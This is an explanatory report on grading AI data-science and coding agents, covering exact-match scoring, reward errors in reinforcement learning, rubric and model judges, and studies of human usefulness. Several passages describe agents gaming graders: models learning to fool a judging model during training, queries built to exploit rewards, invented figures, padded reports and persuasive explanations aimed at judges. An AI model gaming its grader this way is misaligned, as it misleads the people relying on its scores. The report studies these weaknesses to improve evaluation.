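If two agents face the same r and f, grading errors don't change their order, apart from chance. The measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by r − f, so with the values from the invented table, a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.5.

The ranking becomes unfair when the grader treats the agents differently. Imagine two agents that each get 60 of 100 tasks right. One replies with a short sentence, and the other surrounds its answer with tables and suggestions. Suppose that neither grader accepts wrong answers and that recall varies as follows:

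| Agent | Truly correct | Strict grader | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60 | 57 (recall 95%) | 57 (recall 95%) |
| Verbose | 60 | 42 (recall 70%) | 58 (recall 97%) |

The brief agent leads by 15 points under the strict grader but trails by 1 point when the language model grades. The verbose agent would have to get 82 tasks right to overtake it under the strict grader. These recall figures are invented, but the gap between them is much smaller than the gap Zheng and Hsu found between the last-number rule and the language model.

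False positives can distort a ranking too. Suppose every question has four options and two agents can each work out the answer to 60 out of 100. One agent guesses on the remaining 40, while the other reports that it couldn't find an answer. The guesser will be right on about 10 of those, so it scores about 70% and the candid agent scores 60%. Someone relying on the agents' answers might well prefer the candid one.

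### Why the same faults matter more for strong agents

Many grading errors come from particular tasks, such as those with a wrong reference answer. Suppose that 10 tasks out of 100 reject every correct answer, that the other 90 have no faults, and that the agent is as likely to solve a faulty task as any other. An agent that truly solves 20% of the tasks solves 2 of the faulty ones and gets no credit for them. The faults therefore explain only 2 of its 82 recorded failures.

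| Tasks truly solved | Correct answers rejected | All failures | Share of failures caused by faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 82 | 2% |
| 50 | 5 | 55 | 9% |
| 80 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| 95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 66% |

No agent can score above 90%, and a developer studying the strongest agent's failures would spend most of their time on correct answers.

False positives, by contrast, raise weak agents' scores the most, because only incorrect work can produce them. If f is 5%, they add 4 points to the score of an agent that solves 20% of tasks, but only a quarter of a point to one that solves 95%. Together, the two errors narrow the gap between weak and strong agents' scores. They cancel at one true solve rate. With r at 80% and f at 5%, that rate is 20%, because the 4 points lost to false negatives equal the 4 gained from false positives. An agent's total score can therefore be accurate even when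 some of the individual verdicts are wrong.

Task-specific faults are easier to find because strong agents fail the same tasks. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 BIRD questions on which all ten systems passed the ordinary test but had written queries that differed from the reference. On inspection, 31 had a faulty reference, 3 were ambiguous, and only 2 involved real errors by the systems. Benchmark makers could use this kind of shared disagreement to choose which references to check first. It doesn't prove that a reference is wrong, because systems built on similar models can make the same mistakes.

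### What matching teaches a model in training

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task and receives a reward if a grader accepts the result. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Each grading error then affects the model's later behaviour as well as its score.

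The effect on training depends on the kind of grading error. If the grader accepts only a bare number and some correct attempts say "4.33 days", the model learns to leave out the unit, which is fairly harmless. If the reference answer is 3.71 because its author counted the missing delivery as zero days, attempts that make the same mistake earn the reward, and the model learns to treat missing values as zeros. If the grader rejects every attempt, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

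Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. If a correct attempt earns an average reward of r and an incorrect one earns f, random errors shrink the difference to r − f, but correct work still earns more on average as long as r is larger than f. But most of the errors described so far are systematic, because they depend on the task or on the agent's style.

Shang (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, proves a related result for text-to-SQL. If a reward doesn't distinguish queries with a certain error from queries without it, training doesn't consistently push the model to stop making that error. In simulations, rewards based only on results had no effect on errors that didn't change the output. The missing year check in the shop's code is an error of this kind.

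*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. By that standard, a grader that checks only the final number will have a higher false-positive rate than if only the number had to be correct.

**Rejected correct answers.** The evidence on false negatives comes mainly from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based graders had an average recall of 86%, so they rejected 14% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such errors to ordinary words in the model's response or in the reference answer, and reports that training became more effective when a second checker corrected them. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found that when the grader is itself a model, the model being trained can learn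 to produce outputs that fool it. Training reinforces any output that earns a reward, so a grader with few false positives in an ordinary test may have many more by the end of training.

Rewards based on matching results can accept wrong answers. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false-positive rate of 32.8% for such rewards. In the paper's audit of BIRD's training examples, experts also corrected 52% of the reference queries. The same model reached 11% to 16% higher accuracy when trained on the corrected examples than on BIRD's original training set.

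They then trained a stronger model on the corrected examples. It was still 3% to 4% short of the human score on BIRD, and they closed the gap by changing the reward. The new reward combined result matching with a check that the model's query was equivalent to the reference query, and added credit for using the hints given with the questions. Because they made both changes at once, the figures don't show how much of the gain came from removing false positives. But correcting the examples helped much more than changing the reward, and an equivalence check is only useful once the reference queries are right.

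A better grader doesn't always produce a better model. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) tested a reward that also runs each query on hidden, altered copies of the database, much like the 2020 method. When a query had to match on every copy, the share of faulty queries that earned the full reward fell from 29.5% to 16.8%, and the share of queries designed to exploit the reward that did so fell from 54.1% to 1.9%. The stricter rule rejected none of the 2,847 correct queries.

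For training, Rai and colleagues used a milder version of the reward, based on the share of copies matched. A small model trained this way got 8.4% of questions right on the same kind of task, compared with 11.7% for the ordinary reward, though it did 1.6 points better on Spider. They explain that the two rewards differed on only 5% to 7% of attempts, so the training was nearly the same. They ran each version three times from different random starting points, and one of the three runs reversed both results. The experiment therefore doesn't show which reward is better for training, and it didn't test the strict version that had done so well in the audit.

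Exact matching can still work well for training data-science agents when the task leaves little room for choice. Snowflake's *Building Reliable Data Science Agents with DARE-Bench and PRISM-DS* (2026) describes 6,300 tasks built from public datasets. In some, the agent must follow a detailed design and gets a reward of 1.1 if its predictions exactly match the output of reference code. In others, the agent chooses its own method, and the reward depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Training on these rewards raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 4.39 to 37.40 and reduced its coding errors by 48%.

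A gain that large can't be mainly luck, and the fall in coding errors suggests that the model learned to do more of the work properly. Some of the gain could still come from learning what this grader accepts, because Snowflake used the same kind of grading for training and testing. Rescoring the model's work with a grader not used in training would show how much of the gain remains.

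## Grading with rubrics and language-model judges

The graders described so far mostly compare one submitted result with one stored result. But if the shop's owner asks whether she should change courier, the agent might reply with a page of text, a chart and a recommendation, and no single value shows whether the work is good. For tasks like this, benchmark makers usually write a rubric, a list of criteria each worth part of the score. They often give the rubric to a model judge, a language model that reads the agent's work and marks it.

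A language model grading with a rubric can assess whether a chart plots the right data, or whether the agent dealt sensibly with a missing delivery date. But every mark then depends on the model's interpretation of the work, so someone has to compare its marks with those of human graders before relying on them.

### Judging whether two queries mean the same

The narrowest task for a judge is to decide whether an agent's database query means the same as the reference query. *Taming SQL Complexity* describes a system of this kind, which a team at Microsoft built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The judge receives both queries and, optionally, the structure of the database, the results of running the queries and some worked examples. Grading then runs like this:

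1. A script puts dates, filters and formatting into a standard form and compares the text of the two queries. If they match, the agent's query passes.
2. If they don't match, GPT-4 decides whether they are equivalent and gives the main reason for any difference.
3. The system asks GPT-4 three times. If the answers disagree, it can ask up to five times and take the majority.

The team labelled 77 pairs of queries by hand, 56 as equivalent and 21 as not equivalent. The text comparison alone accepted 31 of the equivalent pairs and none of the others, so it would avoid about 40% of the calls to GPT-4 on this set. GPT-4 had a precision of 95% and a recall of 89%.

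Those rates correspond to only 58 of the 77 pairs. GPT-4 accepted 42 of the 47 equivalent pairs and 2 of the 11 that weren't equivalent. If the team left out the other 19 pairs because GPT-4 kept changing its answer, the rates make it look more reliable than it was. The high precision also depends on most of the pairs being equivalent. At the same acceptance rates, precision would be about 83% if only half the pairs were equivalent, though 11 non-equivalent pairs are too few for a firm estimate.

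The team later asked the judge to imagine a small database, work out what each query would return, then change the data and try again. Before this, they rewrote nested queries in a simpler form. On 160 artificial pairs of queries, these changes raised the share of equivalent pairs that the judge recognised from 61% to 95%. But the judge also accepted 13 of the 80 pairs that weren't equivalent, up from 8.

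This design needs only a few short model calls per query, five at most. Its main weakness is that it still relies on a correct reference query. An agent could also try to influence the judge with a comment inside its query, but a script can prevent this by removing comments before the query is judged.

### Counting shared facts

A written answer has no query to compare, so Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HEUREKABENCH*, compare its facts with those in a reference answer. They instruct the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to split both texts into individual claims. Their benchmark has 50 open questions based on published single-cell studies, such as how the mix of cell states changed after chemotherapy in children's nerve tumours. Reviewers reran code for each finding and kept only the findings they could reproduce.

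The judge sees the agent's final answer and the reference, and labels each fact in the reference as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the agent's answer. To count as present, a fact needs support from the data, such as a percentage or the label of a group of cells. The judge then turns the labels into a score:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | All facts present, no contradictions |
| 4 | Most or all facts present, none incorrect |
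| 3 | Some facts present, at least one partial or missing |
| 2 | No facts present, some partial |
| 1 | All facts missing, most incorrect, or a major contradiction |

To check the judge's scores, 11 researchers with experience of single-cell data scored 25 of one agent's answers against the references. Their median score was within one point of the judge's for 24 of the 25. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85.

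This is good evidence that the judge can measure overlap with a reference, though being within one point on a five-point scale is a loose standard. A judge that gave every answer a 2 would be within one point of any score from 1 to 3. The agent scored above 4 on only 4 of the 50 questions in one run, so the sample probably contained few excellent answers. Because the researchers used the same references, their agreement with the judge doesn't show that it can recognise a defensible answer that differs from the reference.

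Panigrahi and colleagues also tell the judge to downgrade hedged claims to partial. Suppose the reference for the courier question contains two facts, that Birch was late least often and that Arrow lost the most parcels. An agent writes that Birch was late least often, at 8%, and that Arrow probably lost the most. The "probably" is justified, because the shop has no record of Birch's losses, but the answer gets a 3. An agent that ignored the gap in the records and stated as fact that Arrow lost the most, with 2 parcels, would get a 5.

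The judge reads only short texts, so most of the effort goes into preparing references that people have checked. An agent could exploit the design by inventing percentages, because the judge never sees the code that should have produced them. It could also make many extra claims, which are penalized only if they contradict the reference. The rules limit this by downgrading facts that appear only in a long list of possibilities.

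### Weighting reasoning, code and result

*DSAEval* (2026) has the judge mark the whole analysis. The benchmark contains 641 problems on 285 datasets. Its makers took popular public notebooks and textbook material, used language models to write questions with reasoning and reference answers, and had experts check them. The judge receives the problem, the reference, the agent's code and report, and any charts. It gives up to 10 points each for reasoning, code and final result, and the total is

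S = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result.

The instructions describe the reference as one possible solution and tell the judge to accept other valid approaches. They also tell it not to penalise a missing chart unless the question asked for one.

One of the published examples shows the advantage of this. The agent had to clean social-media posts, partly by reducing words to their stems, and then score each post's sentiment with VADER. The reference gives "finish amaz workout" a neutral score, probably because VADER doesn't recognise "amaz". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the original posts instead, so "Just finished an amazing workout!" came out positive. It found that 63.7% of posts were positive, compared with 47.8% in the reference. Exact matching would fail this answer, even though scoring the original posts is arguably better than the reference's method. The judge gave the answer 8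 for reasoning, 8 for code and 7 for the result, with an overall score of 7.6.

In another example, the question itself was faulty. The task was to train a forecasting model on the first 5,000 readings from a wind turbine and test it on the next 15, which the question numbered 1000 to 1014. Those readings are inside the training data. The average error was 2.6% in the reference and 77.3% in the agent's answer. The judge gave the agent a total of 3.8 without mentioning the contradiction in the question. It also contradicted itself in its explanation, where it wrote both that the code had calculated the agent's figures correctly and that the code hadn't produced them.

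The scores are hard to interpret because the judge didn't always follow the scale. Under the instructions, a result as good as the reference should get a 5 or 6, and only a much better one should get a 9 or 10. Yet the judge gave a 9 to an agent whose image counts matched the reference exactly. The best model's average of 8.16 therefore doesn't mean it had a success rate of 82%.

The paper says that the judges' scores align closely with human evaluation but gives no figure for the agreement. It averages the scores of two judges, but names the second as GPT-5.1 in one place and GPT-5.2 in another. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, where it ranked second, so it may have helped grade its own output. The researchers rejected a third judge, Doubao-Seed-1.8, because it gave high scores to nearly every model.

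This is the most expensive of the three designs to run, because two models must read a full notebook, report and set of charts for every problem. Agents could also raise their scores by adding material. In the sentiment example, the judge praised eight panels of charts as far more comprehensive than the reference's single pie chart, though the question asked only for the overall distribution. The judge also records whether the report matches the code's output, but this check isn't part of the formula, so an agent that invents a figure loses marks only if the judge lowers another score.

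### One wrong unit under two graders

Suppose an agent answers the question about March deliveries correctly until its last line. It gets a mean of 104 hours, which is 4.33 days. It then reports the average as "104 days". A second agent does the same work and reports "104 hours". Exact matching against 4.33 fails both. A judge using the *DSAEval* formula might mark them like this:

| | Weight | "104 days" | "104 hours" |
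|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.3 | 9 | 9 |
| Code | 0.3 | 9 | 9 |
| Result | 0.4 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The rubric separates an answer the owner could use from one that would badly mislead her. It also gives a developer more information than a plain fail, because the marks show that the first agent's only problem is the unit. But 5.8 out of 10 is generous for an answer wrong by a factor of 24. With full marks for reasoning and code, an agent could get every result completely wrong and still average 6.

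Whether an answer passes therefore also depends on how its marks are combined. Anthropic describes three options: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass the work, and a mixture of the two. With a threshold of 5, "104 days" would pass on the weighted total. A mixed rule could require the result to pass and use the other marks only to show what went wrong. Like counting matching cells in a table, partial credit is better for finding faults than for deciding whether an answer should pass.

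### When judges read the work but don't run it

*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against model judges. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on code that professional data engineers wrote. Each task has its own script, which checks the tables that the agent's program produces. It also grades the agent's process, such as whether it explored the data first and checked its output afterwards.

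The researchers gave the same criteria and weights to two judges, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge marked Claude Opus 4.8's work on all 100 tasks three times. These are the average scores:

| | Script | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 52.1 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Process | 22.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Overall | 74.3 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that language-model judges cannot replace scripts, because the judges gave credit for visible attempts without confirming that they had worked. Opus 4.8, for example, earned 42% of the available marks for checking its own output when scripts did the grading, and 81% to 83% when the judges did.

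The judges had particular trouble with FlinkSQL, a language for querying data that arrives continuously. These queries behave differently depending on timing, which is hard to judge from their text. The judges gave about 17% to one program that the script had scored at 92%, and 90% or more to two that the script had scored at 17%. These errors largely cancelled out, so the judges' FlinkSQL averages of 73 and 75 looked reasonable compared with the script's 67.

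However, the product and process rows of the table greatly exaggerate the gap, because the figures seem to be on different scales. The script's 52.1 and 22.2 add up to its overall score of 74.3, so they are probably points towards the total. The judges' figures are scores out of 100.

The paper's other figures support this reading. In all five of its detailed examples, exploring the data is worth 35% of the process score and checking the output 25%. The scripts gave Opus 4.8 46.6% of the marks for exploring and 42.4% of those for checking. These two parts alone would add up to 26.9 out of 100, more than the reported process score of 22.2. The product's weight averages 62% in the same examples, which would put the scripts' scores at about 84 out of 100 for product and 58 for process. The judges' marks would still be higher, especially for process, but the gap on product would be about 7 points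 instead of 38. The scripts' and judges' overall scores, which are on the same scale, differ by 8 to 10 points.

### Testing the scripts as well as the judges

Meng and colleagues treat the scripts' scores as correct, so any judge's score above the script's counts as the judge's error. But if a script rejects a correct table because of a formatting difference, a judge that accepts the table is right, and the comparison can't distinguish this from leniency.

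The researchers tested the scripts. Each script had to give full marks to the original engineer's code and less than full marks to a version with a deliberate mistake, and experts then reviewed every task. These tests confirm that a script accepts one correct solution and catches one wrong one, but not that it accepts correct solutions written in other ways, which the ELT-Bench script failed to do.

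Across 16 models, 292 of the 1,600 runs scored below 50. In 102 of these, the program finished and wrote a table, but the grading script marked the contents wrong. About a dozen tasks accounted for roughly half of the low scores. Those tasks may be hard, but faulty scripts would produce the same pattern, so some results would be worth checking by hand.

Some of the evidence against the judges stands even if some scripts are too strict. The judges repeatedly awarded more than the maximum, such as 13 to 15 points on a criterion worth 5. GLM 5.2's three marks for the same work sometimes had a standard deviation of more than 55 points out of 100, which means they were near opposite ends of the scale. The judges also gave 17% to a program that the script had scored at 92%, a gap that can't be explained by the script being too strict.

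But the judges in this experiment had to mark the work without seeing it run. The results are good evidence against grading code by reading it instead of running it. They are weak evidence against a judge that can see the output tables, since the experiment didn't test one. Using a script to enforce the maximum marks and calculate the total would remove another source of error. People could also grade the work on which the grading script and the judge disagree, without seeing either score, to find out how much of the remaining gap is due to strict grading scripts.

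Scripts have drawbacks too. Experts had to write and test a separate one for each of the 100 tasks. An agent could also learn to earn marks for checking its output by running a row count at the end of every task, even if it ignored the result.

### Code first, then a judge, then people

A combined design uses each grader for the part it does best:

1. A script runs the agent's code and makes every check that has a definite answer, such as whether the result is within the tolerance.
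2. A judge reviews the work that the script rejected. It sees the code, the output and the reason for the rejection.
3. People review a random sample of the work, including some that the script accepted.

The script can also check that the figures in a report appear in the code's output, which would catch many invented percentages that a fact-counting judge would miss.

Because the judge is given only the outputs the script rejected, it can raise the score but never lower it. In the earlier invented table of 100 tasks, the script accepted 48 of the 60 correct outputs and 2 of the 40 wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the remaining correct outputs and 18% of the remaining wrong ones, the rate at which GPT-4 accepted queries that weren't equivalent. It would add about 11 correct outputs and 7 wrong ones, raising the score from 50% to 68%. The true figure is 60%, so the score would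 go from 10 points too low to 8 points too high.

One way to reduce this problem is to use the language model for less of the grading. Zheng and Hsu used one only to extract the number, which they then checked with code. But this works only when the answer is a number.

For reports, people have to measure the judge's errors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and reviewers who can't see the verdicts read 50 outputs from each of three groups:

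| Group | Tasks | Correct in the sample of 50 | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script accepts | 500 | 48 | 480 |
| Script rejects, judge accepts | 180 | 42 | 151 |
| Both reject | 320 | 3 | 19 |

The estimate is 650 correct outputs, or 65%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The script alone would have reported 50%, and the script and judge together 68%. At ten minutes each, the 150 reviews would take 25 hours, a small part of the time it takes to build a serious benchmark.

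For agents that do research, Anthropic recommends frequently comparing rubric scores with expert judgement, because experts may disagree about what counts as a thorough answer. It also suggests checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict on each task. If they don't, the task or the rubric is unclear, and adjusting the judge won't help much.

The second step also lets an agent whose number fails the script's check pass by writing a persuasive explanation for the judge. Hiding the agent's commentary from the judge would reduce this risk, but that isn't possible when the commentary is the work being graded. In those cases, people need to check a larger sample of the grades, particularly if developers use the scores to train the agent.

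### Changing the rules and grading again

A benchmark's makers can regrade the same saved answers under different rules to see how much the rules matter. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, did this in a study of whether long, profession-specific instructions help an agent. The agent attempted 60 bioinformatics problems from Anthropic's BioMysteryBench three times with the long instructions and three times with a single sentence instead. It solved 46.7% with the long instructions and 56.7% with the single sentence.

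Kassis converted the benchmark's rubrics into fixed rules, with no model judge, and tested them on 32 made-up answers that should have failed. The rules caught only 16. They could accept an answer that named both the right label and a wrong one, or one that said the right label did not apply. Stricter rules, which rejected hedging, negation and long answers, caught 31 of the 32 and still accepted 16 of 17 correct answers.

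The stricter rules changed no scores on the agents' real answers, so the difference stayed at −10.0. The agents hadn't used the loopholes and had no reason to, since nobody had trained them against these rules. An agent trained that way could learn to list several labels.

Fixing two errors in the rules had more effect. One error made the grader reformat sample names and then search for them in their original format, so it rejected correct answers. With the original rules, the difference was −9.4.

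The stricter rules test only for wrong answers that pass, but Kassis also reports how many finished answers the rules rejected, so we can work out how much correct answers being rejected could matter. Over the three runs, the rules marked 7 answers wrong with the long instructions and 15 without them. Even if all 7 were correct and all 15 were wrong, the agent would have solved 50.6% with the long instructions, still about 6 percentage points less than without them. Most of the other failures were runs that reached the limit on time or on the amount of text processed, so they left no finished answer for a different grader to mark.

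## Measuring whether the analysis is useful in practice

Scripts, rubrics and model judges all grade what the agent produced, but the shop's owner wants to know whether using the agent left her better off than doing the work without it. An analysis that fails an exact match may need only a small fix, and one that passes may rely on code that nobody else can maintain. Some researchers therefore study people working with these systems and measure the time they save, the code they keep or the changes they accept.

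### What each kind of failure costs

The benefit of using an agent for one task can be written as

net saving = T − a − c − r − mL

where T is the time the task takes without the agent, a is the time spent instructing it, c the time spent checking its work and r the time spent repairing it. The last term is the chance m that an error survives the checking, multiplied by L, the time that such an error costs later.

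In this invented example, the shop's bookkeeper needs 60 minutes to write a monthly delivery report by hand. With the agent, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and 10 on checking. If she misses a wrong number, the owner changes courier because of it, and undoing the change takes 10 hours.

| Agent's output | Repair (minutes) | Later cost (minutes) | Net saving (minutes) | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
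| Correct | 0 | 0 | 45 | Pass |
| Correct number, but code she must rewrite to use next month | 50 | 0 | −5 | Pass |
| Correct number in the wrong format | 2 | 0 | 43 | Fail |
| Crash with an error message | 15 | 0 | 30 | Fail |
| Plausible wrong number that she notices | 20 | 0 | 25 | Fail |
| Plausible wrong number that she misses | 0 | 600 | −555 | Fail |

Exact matching gives the same mark to a formatting slip that wastes two minutes and an error that wastes ten hours. A crash also wastes fairly little time, because nobody can mistake it for an answer.

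If the bookkeeper notices half of the plausible wrong numbers, she loses an average of 265 minutes to each wrong number, whether or not she notices it. If all the other answers are correct, the agent stops being worth using once about 15% are wrong. She could instead check each answer for 25 minutes and catch nine errors in ten. The agent would then be worth using until about 38% of its answers were wrong, but each correct answer would save her only 30 minutes. With these numbers, the longer check is the better choice once more than about 6% of answers are wrong. An agent's usefulness therefore depends on who checks its work as well as on how often it is right.

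### Programmers who valued code that failed its tests

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how useful generated code is to programmers. They recruited 49 professional programmers and gave each 12 short Python problems. Each problem came with a correct solution and code from one of five language models. The programmers rated whether the two did the same thing, how useful the model's code would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix.

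Of the 213 pieces of code that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) at least somewhat useful. One failing function, which counted even and odd numbers, needed only a short addition to take the absolute value. The programmers rated only 2 of the 77 passing pieces below "somewhat useful". Usefulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with how easy the code seemed to fix and at 0.87 with how accurate it seemed.

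The 42% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems on which the largest model's code had failed but closely resembled the correct solution. The programmers could also see that solution, which makes a mistake much easier to find, and they only estimated how much effort a repair would take, without actually repairing the code.

The researchers then proposed a score that gives failing code partial credit:

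score = min(1, pass + similarity)

Here, pass is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Similarity is 1 minus a fraction, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the code into the reference solution divided by the length of the longer of the two. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, compared with about 0.62 for the tests alone.

Giving credit according to how few characters need changing would be risky for data analysis. The shop's code that doesn't check the year differs from correct code by only a few characters, so it would get nearly full marks, although it produces the kind of error a user is likely to miss. The number of characters to change is a poor measure of repair time when the user first has to discover that something is wrong.

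### How much of the code people keep

Another way to measure usefulness is to see what people do with the code. Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?*, built a platform on which medical researchers could ask a language model to write and debug analysis code. Five researchers with varying coding experience used it to repeat analyses from three published studies, each divided into about ten tasks. They submitted their code once it passed all the tests for the task. Wang and colleagues then measured how much of it had come from the model. These are the medians:

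| Difficulty | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Medium | 44% | 75% | Not given |
| Hard | 96% | 28% | Not given |

The paper summarises this as 80% of the submitted code. The users clearly relied on the model for easy tasks, but the figures for hard tasks vary too much to support any conclusion. Only a few of the five users reached the third study. In a survey, the users rated the platform 4.0 out of 5 for usability and 3.4 for output quality.

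Wang and colleagues conclude that the platform made the researchers more productive. The study can't show this, because nobody did the tasks without the model and the paper reports no working times. The share of code kept is a weak measure of time saved. Someone who spends an hour finding one wrong line in fifty keeps 98% of the code, and someone who can't read code may keep all of it.

The tests also did much of the users' checking for them, and users would not have those tests for a new analysis. This matters because most of the incorrect code in the paper's separate evaluation of the models ran without crashing. When the models saw the error logs and tried again, they fixed many of the crashes, and programs that ran but failed their tests made up a larger share of the remaining errors. In the bookkeeper's table, this moves some failures from the kind that does little harm to the kind that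 could do a lot.

*Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* (Ma and Ji, 2025) tested what people could do without writing any code. Ma and Ji set 33 graduate students at Duke University six prediction tasks from Kaggle, such as identifying poisonous mushrooms. The students could instruct OpenAI's o1 or o3 model only in ordinary language. Ma and Ji ran the resulting code, submitted its predictions to Kaggle and compared the scores with those of people who had entered the same competitions.

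The code produced a valid set of predictions in 95% of cases, and most submissions ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The students' most common tactic was to paste error messages back into the chat until the code worked, so even people who don't edit the code can fix a crash. Simply asking the model to improve its answer also helped. When Ma and Ji tried this with three other models, the second version beat the first in nearly 90% of cases.

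The ranks probably understate how useful the predictions were. The top human scores were so close together that a difference in accuracy too small for a hospital or shop to care much about could lower a rank by many places. However, these were simple tasks with tidy tables. On six harder competitions, with images and other complex data, o3 with a standard prompt beat only about 20% of the human entrants, though those competitions offered prize money and probably attracted stronger teams.

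No group in the classroom worked without a model, so the study doesn't show how much the model helped. The students were studying biostatistics, and in more than half of the chats someone named a particular method or technique. A user without that training might get worse results from the same model.

### Reproducing papers with and without an agent

Measuring time saved requires people to do comparable work with and without an agent. Nadgir and colleagues ran such an experiment after the best agents had nearly solved CORE-Bench. They chose 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, picked one result from each, and asked people to reproduce it from the paper's code and data.

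Five of the researchers each attempted ten papers in a random order, five with an agent and five without, which made 25 sessions of each kind. Two or three people attempted each paper independently, at least one with the agent and at least one without. Nobody worked on a paper they had seen while choosing the sample. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. People working without it could search the web but couldn't use any generative AI. Every session had a three-hour limit.

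Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it, after statistical adjustment, so the agent cut the time by slightly more than half. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.002).

The time limit probably makes the estimate too low. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached three hours without a result, and no session with the agent did. The analysis can only count those five as three-hour sessions, although finishing would have taken longer. If each would have taken six hours, the estimate would rise from 2.11 to about 2.4, assuming the times are averaged on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios. But some of those people might never have succeeded, in which case the agent's benefit was that they could complete the work at all.

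Session length may also understate how much of the person's own time the agent saved. In 19 of the 25 sessions, the agent did everything after the initial set-up, so the person could have done something else in the meantime. In the other six, people stepped in with anything from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. The evaluators said the agent was most helpful with installing software and running code.

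The experiment measured time but not whether the results were right. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers apart from the published ones, and they had deliberately included two papers that earlier replicators couldn't reproduce perfectly. They measured every term in the formula above except the one for missed errors. Checking is also quicker with a published number to compare against than it would be in a new analysis.

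The five participants knew when they had the agent and had a stake in the study, which could have affected how hard they worked. All had master's degrees in data science, and the papers' code had to run in under 45 minutes. The result is good evidence that an agent can save skilled people a lot of time on this kind of work, but much weaker evidence of what it would do for the shop's bookkeeper. It also leaves out what people learn about a paper by working through the code themselves.

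### Software that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

The evidence so far suggests that exact matching underrates agents. The best evidence that automatic grading can also overrate them comes from software development, where METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review in August 2025.

For METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Its code passed all of the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that the projects couldn't accept any of them as they were, including the four that had passed every test.

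| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, passing the tests made little difference. The tests measured whether the code functioned correctly and almost nothing else the projects required.

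The score drops from 38% to zero when readiness is judged as pass or fail. But the reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to finish each submission. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. For all 15, it was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. If these estimates are right, even the submissions that failed the tests saved some time, which would count in their favor if usefulness were measured in minutes.

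That is far from certain. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them hadn't written the original code. The estimates cover only the time to modify the code, not the time a developer needs to read and understand it first. In METR's separate trial, access to early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers working on the same projects. There were also only four passing submissions.

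A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), supports the main finding. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems graded by tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the same projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the work that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

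The reviewers' reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the project and failure to solve the original problem. They had instructions to ignore missing tests, so missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study, don't explain the gap. But the adjustment is uncertain, because the 68% is based on 47 human changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a change after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the standard. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for current agents.

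The tests seldom rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed submissions to 27 problems and found valid work for only one problem, or 4%. The sample is small, so the true figure could be as high as 19%. People had also already screened this benchmark for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers' tests in general can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change.

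Agents look better in everyday use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted changes and 91.0% of changes people made alone. The agent-assisted rate is probably high partly because people chose which changes to submit. But acceptance doesn't prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster and found that only one in nine included a test of the improvement. Including a test made no detectable difference to whether the project accepted the change.

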